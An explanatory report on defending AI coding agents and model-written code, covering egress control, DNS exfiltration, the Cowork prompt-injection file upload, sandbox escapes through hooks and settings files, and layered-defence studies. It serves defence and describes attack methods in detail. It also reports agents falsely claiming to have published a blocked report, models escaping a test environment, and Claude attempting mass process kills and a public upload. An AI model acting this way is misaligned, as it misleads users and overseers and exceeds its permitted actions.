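NIST wants agents to have their own identities, linked to the people responsible for them. It opened the discussion in February with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In October, it followed with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should be distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to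 alter the record of its actions.

Anthropic is less certain and expects the answer may be a blend of the agent's own identity and its user's. The two positions are probably closer than they seem, since an identity linked to a responsible person is already a kind of blend.

NIST acknowledges that existing technical standards don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. Consumer services are further behind than employers, which can issue an account to each agent and keep a central list. A bank or an online shop has no such list for its customers' agents. @IT reports that discussions about how these services should distinguish a customer from the customer's agent are still at an early stage.

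## Which outside services may the code contact?

Code should be able to contact only the services its task needs. Egress control restricts which outside services code can contact and what it can send them. Most products use a list of approved domains, which keeps code from sending data to unapproved servers but does little to stop it from misusing a server on the list.

### Theft, malware and remote control

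NVIDIA treats control of outbound network traffic as mandatory for coding agents. The most obvious reason is to prevent data theft. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which documents a firewall for agents, points out that a single command can read a private login key and send it to an attacker in a web address.

Egress control also keeps hostile programs out. An attacker who has tricked an agent into running one short command often wants that command to download a larger program. The download fails if the attacker's server isn't on the allowlist.

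Attackers can also use an outgoing connection to control the machine. In a reverse shell, code in the sandbox connects to the attacker's computer and runs whatever commands come back. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's testers attacked agents whose network limits blocked reverse shells. Their attacks were slower and less reliable because they had to work through the agent at every step, keeping it cooperative, getting past its output filters and restarting sessions after it refused.

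The testers could still often extract credentials by persuading agents to print them in the chat. Egress control can't prevent this, because users need to read the agent's replies. Egress control also depends on the sandbox's file restrictions. Anthropic warns that code with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for instance by altering a program that runs outside it.

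### One web request, step by step

GitHub's firewall puts the agent in one container and a proxy in another. (A proxy is a program that passes on network traffic for others.) Suppose a script in the agent's container requests a page from `https://api.github.com`:

1. The script needs the numerical address of `api.github.com`, so it asks a resolver, a server that translates names into addresses. The firewall permits questions only to chosen resolvers, by default Google's.
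2. The script tries to connect to that address. A kernel rule in the container changes the destination, so the connection goes to the proxy instead. This works even if the script has settings that tell it to ignore proxies.
3. The proxy reads the domain name, which the script sends unencrypted as it opens the connection. It checks a denylist first and then an allowlist, and refuses any domain that is on neither.
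4. If the domain passes, the proxy connects to GitHub and relays encrypted data in both directions. Only the script and GitHub have the keys to read it.

Rules on the host drop almost all traffic that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from containers the agent starts. If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection rather than gaining an unrestricted one. An attacker with full control of the host could delete these rules, but could already read everything on the machine.

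The agent also needs to reach its language model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a product built this way, which sends those requests through a dedicated credential broker.

| Point on the route | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Resolver | The name `api.github.com` |
| Kernel rules | Numerical addresses and ports |
| Proxy, without decryption | The domain, the port and the amount of data |
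| Proxy, with decryption | The whole request and reply |
| GitHub's server | The whole request, including any credentials |

Without decryption, the proxy can't distinguish a script that reads a bug report from one that uploads the company's source code, because both connect to the same domain. It also relies on the script to supply the correct domain name. Anthropic warns that code may be able to bypass Claude Code's proxy by domain fronting, in which the code names an approved domain when it connects, then requests a different one inside the encrypted connection. This can work when one hosting company serves both domains.

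A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the full web address, so a rule could permit only pages under `/myorg/`. The proxy presents its own certificate, which the container is configured to trust, and then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. GitHub's firewall creates a new certificate authority for each session and makes it valid for at most a day. Decryption has two drawbacks: programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working, and the proxy handles any passwords sent through it in readable form. GitHub leaves decryption off by default, which seems reasonable if the list of permitted domains contains only a few trusted ones, but less so if it includes large public services.

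### Why name lookups need their own rule

A name lookup can carry data out of a sandbox even if the script never connects to anything. Suppose an attacker owns the domain `evil.example` and runs its DNS server. A script that has read the password `x7Qp` looks up `x7Qp.evil.example`. The resolver has no stored address for that name, so it forwards the query to the attacker's server, which records the name, without going through the proxy. Each part of a name can have up to 63 characters, so the sales assistant's 20-character database password would fit in one lookup.

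GitHub's rule about resolvers blocks DNS queries sent directly to an attacker's server, but a trusted resolver would still forward a query for the attacker's domain. AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic* describes a filter for queries that go through Amazon's resolver. Customers can block domains they know to be bad or allow only domains they trust. Allowing only trusted domains is much safer, since anyone can register a new domain in minutes.

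A simpler solution is to block all name lookups inside the sandbox. The script gives the proxy a name, and the proxy looks it up only after approving it. This suits sandboxes such as Claude Code's, whose only route to the internet is a proxy outside the sandbox. In ChatGPT's environment for running code, name lookups left a path to the outside open until OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, though The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had misused it.

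Traffic other than web requests needs rules too. GitHub's firewall drops it, so the sales assistant couldn't reach its database if the database uses its own protocol, as most do. Docker's sandbox lets users permit such a connection by giving the server's IP address and port, according to *Policies*, the manual for its network rules. Docker always blocks UDP and ICMP, two basic types of internet traffic that its proxy doesn't handle.

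### How much access to allow

Products offer four main settings, often in combination.

| Setting | Work it permits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Editing, calculating and testing with software that is already installed | Downloads and outside queries fail |
| Fixed allowlist | Routine tasks that use known services | Somebody has to maintain the list, and code can misuse the services on it |
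| Approval for each new destination | Varied work with a person present | The agent has to wait, and people approve out of habit |
| Open access | Web research, and any package or online service | Code can send anything it can read to anyone |

Codex has no network access by default, whether it runs on the user's computer or in OpenAI's cloud. It can still fix a bug and run the tests if the project's packages are already installed. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user asks Codex, with open network access, to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report includes an instruction to run a short script, which sends the project's latest commit message to a stranger's server. A fixed allowlist would block the message even if the agent ran the script.

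A "no network" setting can still allow some traffic. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to GitHub and to connectors, which link Claude to other online services, bypasses the network setting. Anthropic advises users to turn off connectors they don't need. Docker's strictest setting blocks even the model's provider, so an agent that relies on an online model can't work until the user adds an exception.

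OpenAI acknowledges that writing an allowlist takes some trial and error. Its preset list for software projects has about 70 domains. GitHub's Copilot agent makes the job easier by adding a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Matching rules also differ between products. An entry for `example.com` covers `shop.example.com` in GitHub's firewall for Copilot but not in Docker's sandbox, so a list copied from one to the other may permit more or less than its author intended.

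When Claude Code runs on a user's own computer, it prompts the user to refuse each new domain, allow it once or allow it permanently. This is convenient for someone exploring an unfamiliar project, but it is weak protection against data theft. Users approve nearly every prompt, and a proxy that can't read the traffic can't show them what the code is trying to send. Administrators can have Claude Code block unlisted domains without prompting, which is probably better for unattended agents because nobody is there to answer.

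### Installing packages

Package installation is the hardest case for egress control because agents need it constantly and it means running a stranger's code. NVIDIA's testers found it an extremely effective way past an agent's defences. They created malicious packages and asked the agent to install them from a web address. Such requests look ordinary, so models that review commands also tend to accept them.

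An allowlist can't separate good packages from malicious ones when the same registry serves both. If the list includes `pypi.org`, the main registry for Python, the code can download a malicious package published there, but the list may prevent that package from sending anything to its author.

One option is to let the sandbox contact a mirror, a server run by the company that holds copies of packages, but not the public registry. NVIDIA recommends allowing installation only from validated repositories and blocking it from arbitrary web addresses. A mirror of vetted packages would also protect against package names that models invent, because it wouldn't contain a package that an attacker had just registered under such a name. But a mirror that automatically copies whatever the public registry publishes adds little protection, and vetting packages takes time.

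A project can also pin versions by recording exactly which version of each package it uses, often with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. The installer then rejects anything else. This blocks a malicious update to a package that was harmless when somebody chose it, but doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious. Anthropic points out that checking and pinning software doesn't prevent prompt injection. A trusted connector to GitHub can still load a document in which an attacker has planted instructions. Users can't pin an online service, because its operator can change it after they approve it.

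A third approach is to install packages in a separate stage, before the agent starts. In Codex's cloud version, a setup script runs with full internet access, and then the agent runs with the network off. An attacker can't use a prompt injection to choose what the script installs, because the model isn't running yet. A malicious package could still use the network during setup, so secrets and private data should stay out of that stage as far as possible. Malicious code that runs later, while the agent is working, may have access to more data but can't send it out with the network off.

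Anthropic's cloud sessions also have a setup stage. The setup script runs before the session's environment variables are set, and Anthropic's proxy doesn't add stored keys to its requests, so a malicious installer could steal less. Anthropic then saves the resulting file system and reuses it for about a week. This makes new sessions start faster, but a malicious package installed during setup would be in every session that starts from that copy. The network setting also applies during setup, so installation fails if the user chooses no access. Codex is therefore stricter than Anthropic with the agent by default, but looser with the setup script.

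Agents often add packages halfway through their work, which a separate setup stage prevents. A sensible compromise is to install the known packages during setup and let the agent get others from a vetted mirror. The sales assistant, which only occasionally needs a package for an unusual file format, could work this way.

### The Cowork file upload

In January 2026, researchers at the security company PromptArmor found a way to steal files from Claude Cowork through a domain that Anthropic had to allow. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only the domains on a list. The list included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's online service, which also stores files for customers.

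In the attack Anthropic describes, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy checked the upload's destination but not whose account would receive the files, so it let the upload through.

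The virtual machine worked as intended throughout the attack, and Claude never contacted a forbidden server. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) called the attack a creative workaround. But Anthropic might have anticipated it. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the underlying flaw was known before Cowork existed.

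Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and allows only those that carry the session's own token. A request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the code.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. However, code that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy, and the outer list would still permit the upload. That attack is much harder than hiding instructions in a document, so the fix is still a large improvement.

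### What an allowed domain permits

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as granting a capability, because code can use every function it can reach through an allowed domain. It had previously thought of its own allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Anthropic allowed its own service so that Claude could work, but this also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

Many default lists are permissive by this standard. Both Anthropic and Docker warn about allowing all of `github.com`, where anyone can open an account and publish or receive files. Yet OpenAI's preset list and the default list for Anthropic's cloud sessions both include it. Anthropic's list also includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, where anyone can rent storage. Anthropic says it screens traffic from these sessions for malicious requests, but a list this broad can't by itself keep data from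 reaching an attacker's account.

Approved services have been a weak point elsewhere too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under evaluation had left their test environment through a service they were allowed to use. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that in October researchers found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let agents send data outside approved networks.

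Narrower rules can limit what code does at an approved domain. GitHub lets Copilot users approve a single path on a server instead of the whole domain. OpenAI lets Codex users permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the types of web request meant for reading. That would block most uploads, although a GET request can still carry a password in the web address. Cowork couldn't have used this rule for Anthropic's service, because sending a question to the model is a kind of upload.

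A proxy that understands a particular service can be more precise. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the credential broker for GitHub refuses programmed requests about any repository that the user hasn't attached to the session. According to Anthropic's current manual, the broker doesn't limit which branches a push can update, although the company's 2025 description said it did. Teams that want to protect their main branch should therefore restrict pushes to it on GitHub itself.

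The safest services to allow are those where an attacker can't open an account. The sales assistant needs only two, the company's database and its package mirror, and the company runs both. If a customer's comment led the model to send the database password to a website, the connection would fail. Uploading the password to the mirror would also fail, as long as the company lets the assistant download packages but not publish them.

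## What does each defence catch that the other misses?

Scanners can find flaws in code that people keep, and sandboxes limit the harm that code does while it runs. Neither defence would catch a script that does no damage and contains no security flaw but gives a sales manager the wrong total.

### Five failures of the sales assistant

Suppose the sales assistant has the protections described so far. A scanner checks its scripts. The code can read the spreadsheet but write only in its workspace, an output folder that starts empty. It has 30 seconds to run, a database account that can read three columns, and network access only to the database and the package mirror.

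The script could delete the wrong files while tidying up, loop forever, or follow the instruction in a customer's comment and send the database password to a stranger. It could also produce an unsafe web page. Suppose the manager asks for a page of customers' comments on the worst-selling products, and the script builds it like this:

```python
for comment in comments:
    page += "<li>" + comment + "</li>"
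```

If a customer's comment contains a `<script>` tag, the browser of anyone who opens the page may run the code in it. Programmers call this script injection. The usual fix is `html.escape(comment)`, which makes the browser display the comment as plain text.

Finally, the script could get its sums wrong. Suppose it combines the orders with a list of promotions before adding them up:

```python
merged = orders.merge(promotions, on="product", how="left")
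```

If lamps were in two promotions, every lamp order appears twice. Lamp sales fell from €15,000 to €10,000, but the script reports €20,000, so the manager concludes that lamps are doing well.

The table shows what each defence would do about each failure.

| Failure | Scanner | Workspace boundary | Resource limit | Scoped credential | Egress control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong files | Rarely helps | Protects files outside the workspace | No help | Protects the database | Protects files on unapproved services |
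| Loops forever | Finds some obvious loops | No help | Stops the script | Can limit the load on the database | Blocks calls to unapproved paid services |
| Sends the password out | Finds some obvious cases | Hides other secrets, but not this one | No help | Limits what a thief can do | Blocks unapproved destinations |
| Writes a page open to script injection | May find the flaw | No help | No help | No help | No help |
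| Computes a wrong total | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |

The workspace boundary does not stop the script from deleting files it is allowed to change. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, ran disguised dangerous commands in a real operating-system sandbox. Of the 66 that properly tested the sandbox, five took effect, and three of those deleted files inside the workspace. Another deleted a test file outside the workspace, on a different disk, although the sandbox blocked writing there. Deletion is therefore worth testing separately from writing. Deletions inside the workspace would do little harm in the sales assistant's case because its folder starts empty, but a coding agent's workspace contains the whole project.

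A resource limit stops an endless loop in the script, but not necessarily work the script has started elsewhere. If the script sends the database a huge query and the timer then kills the script, the database may keep running the query. The administrator needs to set a separate limit on the database account.

Egress control stops the script from sending the password directly to a stranger's server, but the script could put the password in the web address of an image on the report page. When the manager opens the page, the browser requests the image and sends the password with the request, because the sandbox's network rules don't apply to the manager's browser. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that a workspace boundary doesn't hide a password kept in an environment variable. A credential broker would solve both problems, because the script would never have the password.

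A scoped credential limits the damage from the SQL injection in the earlier example, where the page used the assistant's own database account. It doesn't limit the damage from script injection, because the injected code runs in the reader's browser and may be able to use the reader's login. If the manager reading the page can change prices on the internal sales site, the customer's code might be able to change them too.

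### The wrong total

None of the five defences reliably catches the wrong total, because the script does nothing forbidden. It reads permitted data, finishes on time and saves its answer in the right folder. NVIDIA explicitly excludes inaccurate output from its sandboxing guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

A test for this specific mistake would catch it. The script could compare the total before and after combining the tables, or add `validate="many_to_one"` to the merge, which makes the data library report an error if a product appears twice in the list of promotions. But someone has to think of the check, and a model that overlooked the problem in its script may also overlook it in its tests. Comparing the result with a figure from the accounts department would be a more independent check.

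Defences can also cause wrong answers. If the network filter blocks a query for last quarter's sales, a script that ignores errors may treat those sales as zero. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a filter that refused four attempts by an agent to publish a status report. Each time, the agent told the user it had published the report. The harness should report blocked actions directly to the user.

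### When files leave the sandbox

A sandbox can't replace a scanner, mainly because it has no control over what the files an agent wrote in it do once people use them elsewhere. The manager opens the report page in a browser, a programmer merges an agent's code, and a company publishes a package that strangers install.

Some project files can run before anyone merges or publishes them. Docker lists several kinds that an agent can change in its workspace and that may later run on the user's own computer or on a build server:

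| Type of file | When it can run |
|---|---|
| Git hooks | When someone commits or pushes code, among other actions |
| Build files | When someone builds the project or installs its packages |
| Editor settings | When someone opens the project |
| Agent settings | Automatically, through hooks and start-up commands |
| Settings for continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests each change | When someone pushes code |

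Git hooks are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the usual list of changes, so Docker tells users to check them separately. Docker's *Workspace trust* recommends treating all of an agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors released fixes, while Google downgraded the two findings about its products.

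NVIDIA bans agents from editing configuration files, even with the user's approval, to guard against this kind of fault. A malicious hook added to a shared project can affect everyone who downloads the project. The ban also covers files of standing instructions for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`, because an attacker can use them to influence later sessions. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions, since a malicious instruction saved in memory reloads each time the agent starts.

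Another fix is to extend the sandbox to hooks and add-on tools. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole editor and everything it starts. This protects the programmer who uses the sandbox, but not a colleague who downloads the same project and opens it without one.

Keeping an agent's changes out of the original project gives people time to check them. Docker's *Workflow patterns* describes a mode where the agent works on a private copy, and its changes stay there until the user fetches or pushes them. In Docker's direct mode, the agent's changes appear in the user's project immediately. The private copy seems the better default for unattended work, although it adds a step for someone who wants to watch the code change in their editor.

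No list of protected files will be complete. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, points out that programs may recognise a runnable folder by its contents, so a rule that protects it by name can miss a copy under another name. His fix is to protect the files that make a folder runnable. But an agent's job often requires editing build files and tests, and Commey concludes that only a review of the change can show whether those edits are safe.

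Published packages raise a similar problem. A package can carry provenance, a signed record of where and how it was built, which can show that it came from the expected project but not that its code is harmless. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, mentions a self-spreading attack on the npm registry in which the malicious packages had valid provenance.

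### Settings that ran too early

Claude Code's trust prompt failed because the program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic received three reports of faults like this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, if a developer downloaded a project to review a pull request and the project's settings contained a hook, Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before displaying the prompt.

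A scanner that checks only program code would probably not have examined the settings. The sandbox for shell commands would not have helped either if the hook ran outside it. Anthropic fixed each case by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to be as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as they would be about a request from the internet.

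The repair doesn't protect a user who accepts the prompt without checking the project. Maher describes research by his company, Datadog, on how a trusted project's settings can influence a coding agent before the user types anything. Showing users what they are agreeing to would help. Docker's sandbox tool does this for one type of settings file by displaying the commands before it runs them on the user's computer.

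### An order of checks

These failures suggest an order for checking code that will leave the sandbox:

1. Confine the agent before it runs anything.
2. Run tests inside the sandbox.
3. Scan the code that comes out.
4. Have someone review it.
5. Release it with few permissions.

Sandboxing has to come first because testing means running the code and often installing packages. Scanning the code beforehand would not make this safe, since malicious code can get past a scanner. Rempe's advice for the Cloud Security Alliance also lists the sandbox first, then static analysis, then human approval. NVIDIA notes that a quick filter before each command may still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

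Testing before scanning avoids spending time on alarms about code that doesn't work. If the agent changes the code in response to an alarm, the tests have to run again, in case the change broke something.

The scanner should run outside the agent's control, with settings the agent can't edit. Otherwise the agent could suppress warnings by switching off a rule. Many teams scan code after a push, but a push can also run the CI settings, so an agent's changes to them could take effect before anyone has reviewed them. Comparing the CI files with their original version before pushing is safer. NVIDIA suggests committing the project before the agent starts, which provides a clean version for this comparison.

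People review the code after the automatic checks so that they spend their time on what scanners handle badly, such as missing permission checks, edited build files and suspicious totals. Their approval should apply only to the exact version they read. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get a file approved, replace its contents and run the new code. Jing fixed this by comparing the file with a fingerprint of the approved version just before running it.

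Some flaws will survive all of this, which is why the released program should have few permissions.

The full sequence would be excessive for a script that the sales assistant runs once and throws away. That script mainly needs a sandbox and a check on its total. But if the script produces a web page, the page leaves the sandbox, so the service should scan the code that built the page or use a fixed template that handles comments safely.

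### Tests of separate and combined defences

Nobody has yet measured how well this whole sequence works. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers in July 2026 and found that none of the five on isolation systems or the six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Readers could not tell which stops more attacks, or whether combining them helps. Several studies have since tested defences separately and together.

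Singh and Srinivasa gave an agent 18 tasks containing attacks and 12 harmless ones, and ran each task twice with each set of defences. Their filter checked the agent's requests before they ran, and their sandbox cut off the network. In the combined versions, a program outside the sandbox sent the requests that the filter had approved.

| Defences | Harmful runs (of 36) | Harmless runs completed (of 24) |
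|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Filter | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check for lines from secret files | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm, but it also broke every harmless task that needed the network. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox fixed those tasks but allowed some of the harm again, because the filter checked only each request's destination, not its contents. Checking requests for complete lines from secret files helped, but missed a password sent without the rest of its line.

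In a smaller follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa permitted only four exact messages. This blocked both attack runs, but also both harmless ones, because the agent had written its line breaks differently. A version that allowed for such formatting differences blocked the attacks and let the harmless messages through. These tests were small and used one local model, but they show that adding a defence can reopen a route that another had closed.

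A filter can also check the text of a message before the agent sends it, while a basic sandbox controls only where the message goes. But a filter may have only a file's name to check. The sandbox acts on the file the program opens, so in the tests it stopped changes that the filter had allowed to protected files the agent reached under another name.

Jing tested 117 disguised attacks. With no defences, 98.3% succeeded. Checks on commands and approvals cut this to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox cut it to 7.7%. Jing partly simulated the sandbox for these figures, but in a test of the real one, turning it off let 45 of 88 commands run that it had blocked. The complete system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, because the command checks permitted some folders that the sandbox didn't.

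The fingerprint check on approved files made no difference to the disguised attacks, but it increased the failure rate of attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. A test with only the disguised attacks would not have shown this benefit.

Commey's comparison comes closest to what Rashidi asked for. It tests defences against 74 attacks, including recreations of ten publicly reported incidents. An allowlist alone stopped eight, and an allowlist with a sandbox for commands stopped 18. Neither stopped any of the eight attacks that planted a file for another program to run later. Commey's own system uses a broker to handle every request for files, programs or the network. It let two of the 74 attacks succeed and held 14 for a person to decide on. It also failed to complete three of seven ordinary programming workflows, including one that built a program.

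Commey then removed defences one at a time. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks succeed. Removing either of two protections against a file-swapping attack changed nothing, but with both gone the attack succeeded in all ten trials. A layer can therefore look useless when removed alone if another layer does the same job. This kind of test is nevertheless standard. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that evaluations of 16 of the 19 layered defences it sampled measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating it.

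*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) also compares checking text with enforcing rules at run time. A filter that matched text patterns blocked 43.9% of 132 attacks, while run-time enforcement blocked 93.9%. A language model acting as reviewer blocked every attack, but also 98.3% of the harmless requests, which would make it useless in practice.

These studies don't amount to a shared benchmark, because each uses different attacks, and Jing and Commey tested their own systems. As a low-effort improvement, Rashidi suggests testing access-control systems on the denylist bypasses that Chen and Lin collected. He also notes that none of the access-control papers he surveyed addresses overeager actions. Such actions may use permissions the agent legitimately has, so a system that checks only permissions could let them through.

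The bigger gap is that Singh and Srinivasa, Jing and Commey all measured harmful actions, but none ran a conventional scanner on finished code or counted wrong answers. A team therefore can't use their results to work out how much scanning adds to a sandbox. To find out, researchers would need to give agents the same tasks with and without each defence, then count the harm during the run, the flaws in the code left afterwards and the wrong answers.

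## Why use several layers, and which should carry the weight?

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. It works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. Nearly all the vendors and public bodies that advise on model-written code recommend it, and the vendors mostly want the main safeguard to be a boundary outside the model. They disagree more about how far to trust one model to check another.

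### The arithmetic of two layers

As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks and the sandbox boundary behind it fails to stop 2%. If they fail independently, 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%, of attacks get past both. Even this fairly poor filter cuts successful attacks to a fifth of what the boundary alone would let through.

Suppose that a single fault defeats both layers in 1% of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. Both layers then fail in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.004, or about 1.4%, of cases. Most of that comes from the shared fault. Halving the filter's miss rate would reduce the total to 1.2%, while halving the rate of the shared fault would reduce it to 0.9%. A team with a reasonable filter and sandbox may therefore gain more by looking for weaknesses the two share than by improving either one.

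Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%.

But boundaries don't usually fail at random. An operating-system rule that blocks a write today will block the same write tomorrow unless somebody changes something. It may be more realistic to assume that the boundary has a hole on 2% of machines and none on the rest. An attacker who keeps trying then fails on 98% of machines, but on the others only has to get past the filter once, which is almost certain in 100 attempts.

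| Assumption | Success in one attempt | Success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers fail at random and independently | 0.4% | 33% |
| The same, plus a shared fault in 1% of attempts | 1.4% | 75% |
| The filter fails at random, but the boundary has a hole on 2% of machines | 0.4% | 2% |

Under the last assumption, a persistent attacker succeeds on about 2% of machines with or without the filter. This is a good reason to rely mainly on the boundary against deliberate attacks. The filter is still valuable against accidents and one-off attacks.

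A filter can also alert people to an attack. The one in the example would block about 80 of the 100 attempts, enough that someone should notice. Claude Code's auto mode hands over to the user after 20 blocks in a session. In the first row, that would happen after about 25 attempts, by which point the attacker would have had about a 10% chance of succeeding.

Real defences are also more likely to fail under repeated attack. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would be about 10%, but the single-attempt figure is rounded, so the difference may not mean much.

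### When layers fail together

A single settings file can control several layers, so one malicious edit to a project's agent settings could permit a command that the filter used to block and add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's ban on such edits guards against this attack. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Codex's standard workspace setting makes the folders for its own settings and Git's records read-only. GitLab, which hosts code and runs its own agent platform, reads an agent's settings only from a project's default branch. A change to them therefore takes effect only after it is merged, which helps if somebody reviews it.

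A proxy can be another shared cause of failure, because it often both controls network access and handles credentials. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the flaw in Docker's credential broker affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, because their integrations used the same code. Having a separate key for each service would not have prevented the flaw from exposing all the keys. Companies also share components. GitLab's sandbox uses Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime, so a bug in the runtime could affect both companies' products, though both could also use the same fix.

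Counting layers can be misleading if several depend on the same kernel. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Four rely on the guest kernel, so code that took over that kernel could defeat all four. The other two operate from outside it and would keep working. Anthropic deliberately keeps the inner four simple and relies on the outer two for most of the protection.

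One layer can switch off another. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

Using one model as both author and reviewer creates a less obvious shared cause of failure. NVIDIA's testers found that agents often complied when the testers claimed to be "debugging" or to be administrators. They also succeeded by building up a harmless-looking conversation and then pretending to discover that an error involved a secret. A reviewer that reads the same conversation may be misled by the same story. NVIDIA says a model that judges another model's actions is unreliable in the same way as the model it judges.

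Using a different company's model as the reviewer probably helps, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. In the review test by Yang and colleagues, the four best models each missed about a quarter of the 265 flaws, and all eight models missed the same 23. If the misses had been independent, the best four would have missed only about one flaw in common (0.25^4 × 265), and all eight even fewer. Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, so adding a second model as reviewer helps much less than it would if misses were independent.

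### What vendors recommend

NVIDIA's security testers give filters the smallest role. NVIDIA says operating-system restrictions should make blocks on individual commands redundant, except as a backup for a badly configured sandbox. In its account of the PandasAI flaw, NVIDIA warns that relying only on filtering creates a "false sense of security".

NVIDIA's testers later ranked the defences they recommend for agents. They put restricting who can use the agent first, because many of the agents they tested held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company network. Sandboxing comes next, followed by network controls and keeping secrets away from the agent. Using a recent model comes last, though NVIDIA says recent models make better reviewers than older ones.

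Anthropic also says developers should contain the agent's environment first and then steer the model. It bases this partly on two incidents in which the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect: the employee who pasted in a malicious prompt and the upload of files from Cowork. Anthropic describes its auto mode classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

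Yet in August 2026 Anthropic made that classifier the default way to approve actions in Claude Code on several plans, and in October it announced that it would soon do the same in most Claude apps on those plans. This is consistent with putting the environment first as long as a sandbox is running, because the classifier replaces approval prompts and leaves the boundary in place. But Anthropic says the model's defences have to compensate where no boundary is available, and that it built auto mode for this purpose. On a machine without a sandbox, the classifier is therefore the main defence, even though it missed about one in six overeager actions in Anthropic's own test.

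The classifier is still worth having because it can catch harm that an agent's permissions allow. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An agent that manages servers may need permission to stop processes, so a boundary could not easily have blocked these commands without also blocking legitimate ones.

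In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that too, but a narrow list of permitted domains could have blocked it as well. Anthropic chose these examples itself, so they show that the classifier can help but not how often it does.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way, using the sandbox to limit what Codex can access and training to shape how it uses that access. As an example of harm that the sandbox alone would not prevent, OpenAI says Codex could add malicious code to a project's copy of Prettier, a tool that formats code. Git often ignores the folder that contains Prettier, so the change might not appear in the list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox.

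OpenAI relies on training to reduce this risk, but training can't guarantee that a model will resist every attack. Running the editor inside the sandbox as well, as NVIDIA suggests, would give stronger protection but be somewhat less convenient.

### What public bodies recommend

Public bodies and industry groups mostly recommend combining defences without ranking them. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Rempe recommends using code review as well as a sandbox, and treating the model as an "untrusted advisor", so that a separate trusted program checks permissions and decides what runs. Rempe also suggests allowing only certain kinds of code, such as mathematical functions. This restriction could suit a narrow data assistant, but a coding agent could hardly work under it.

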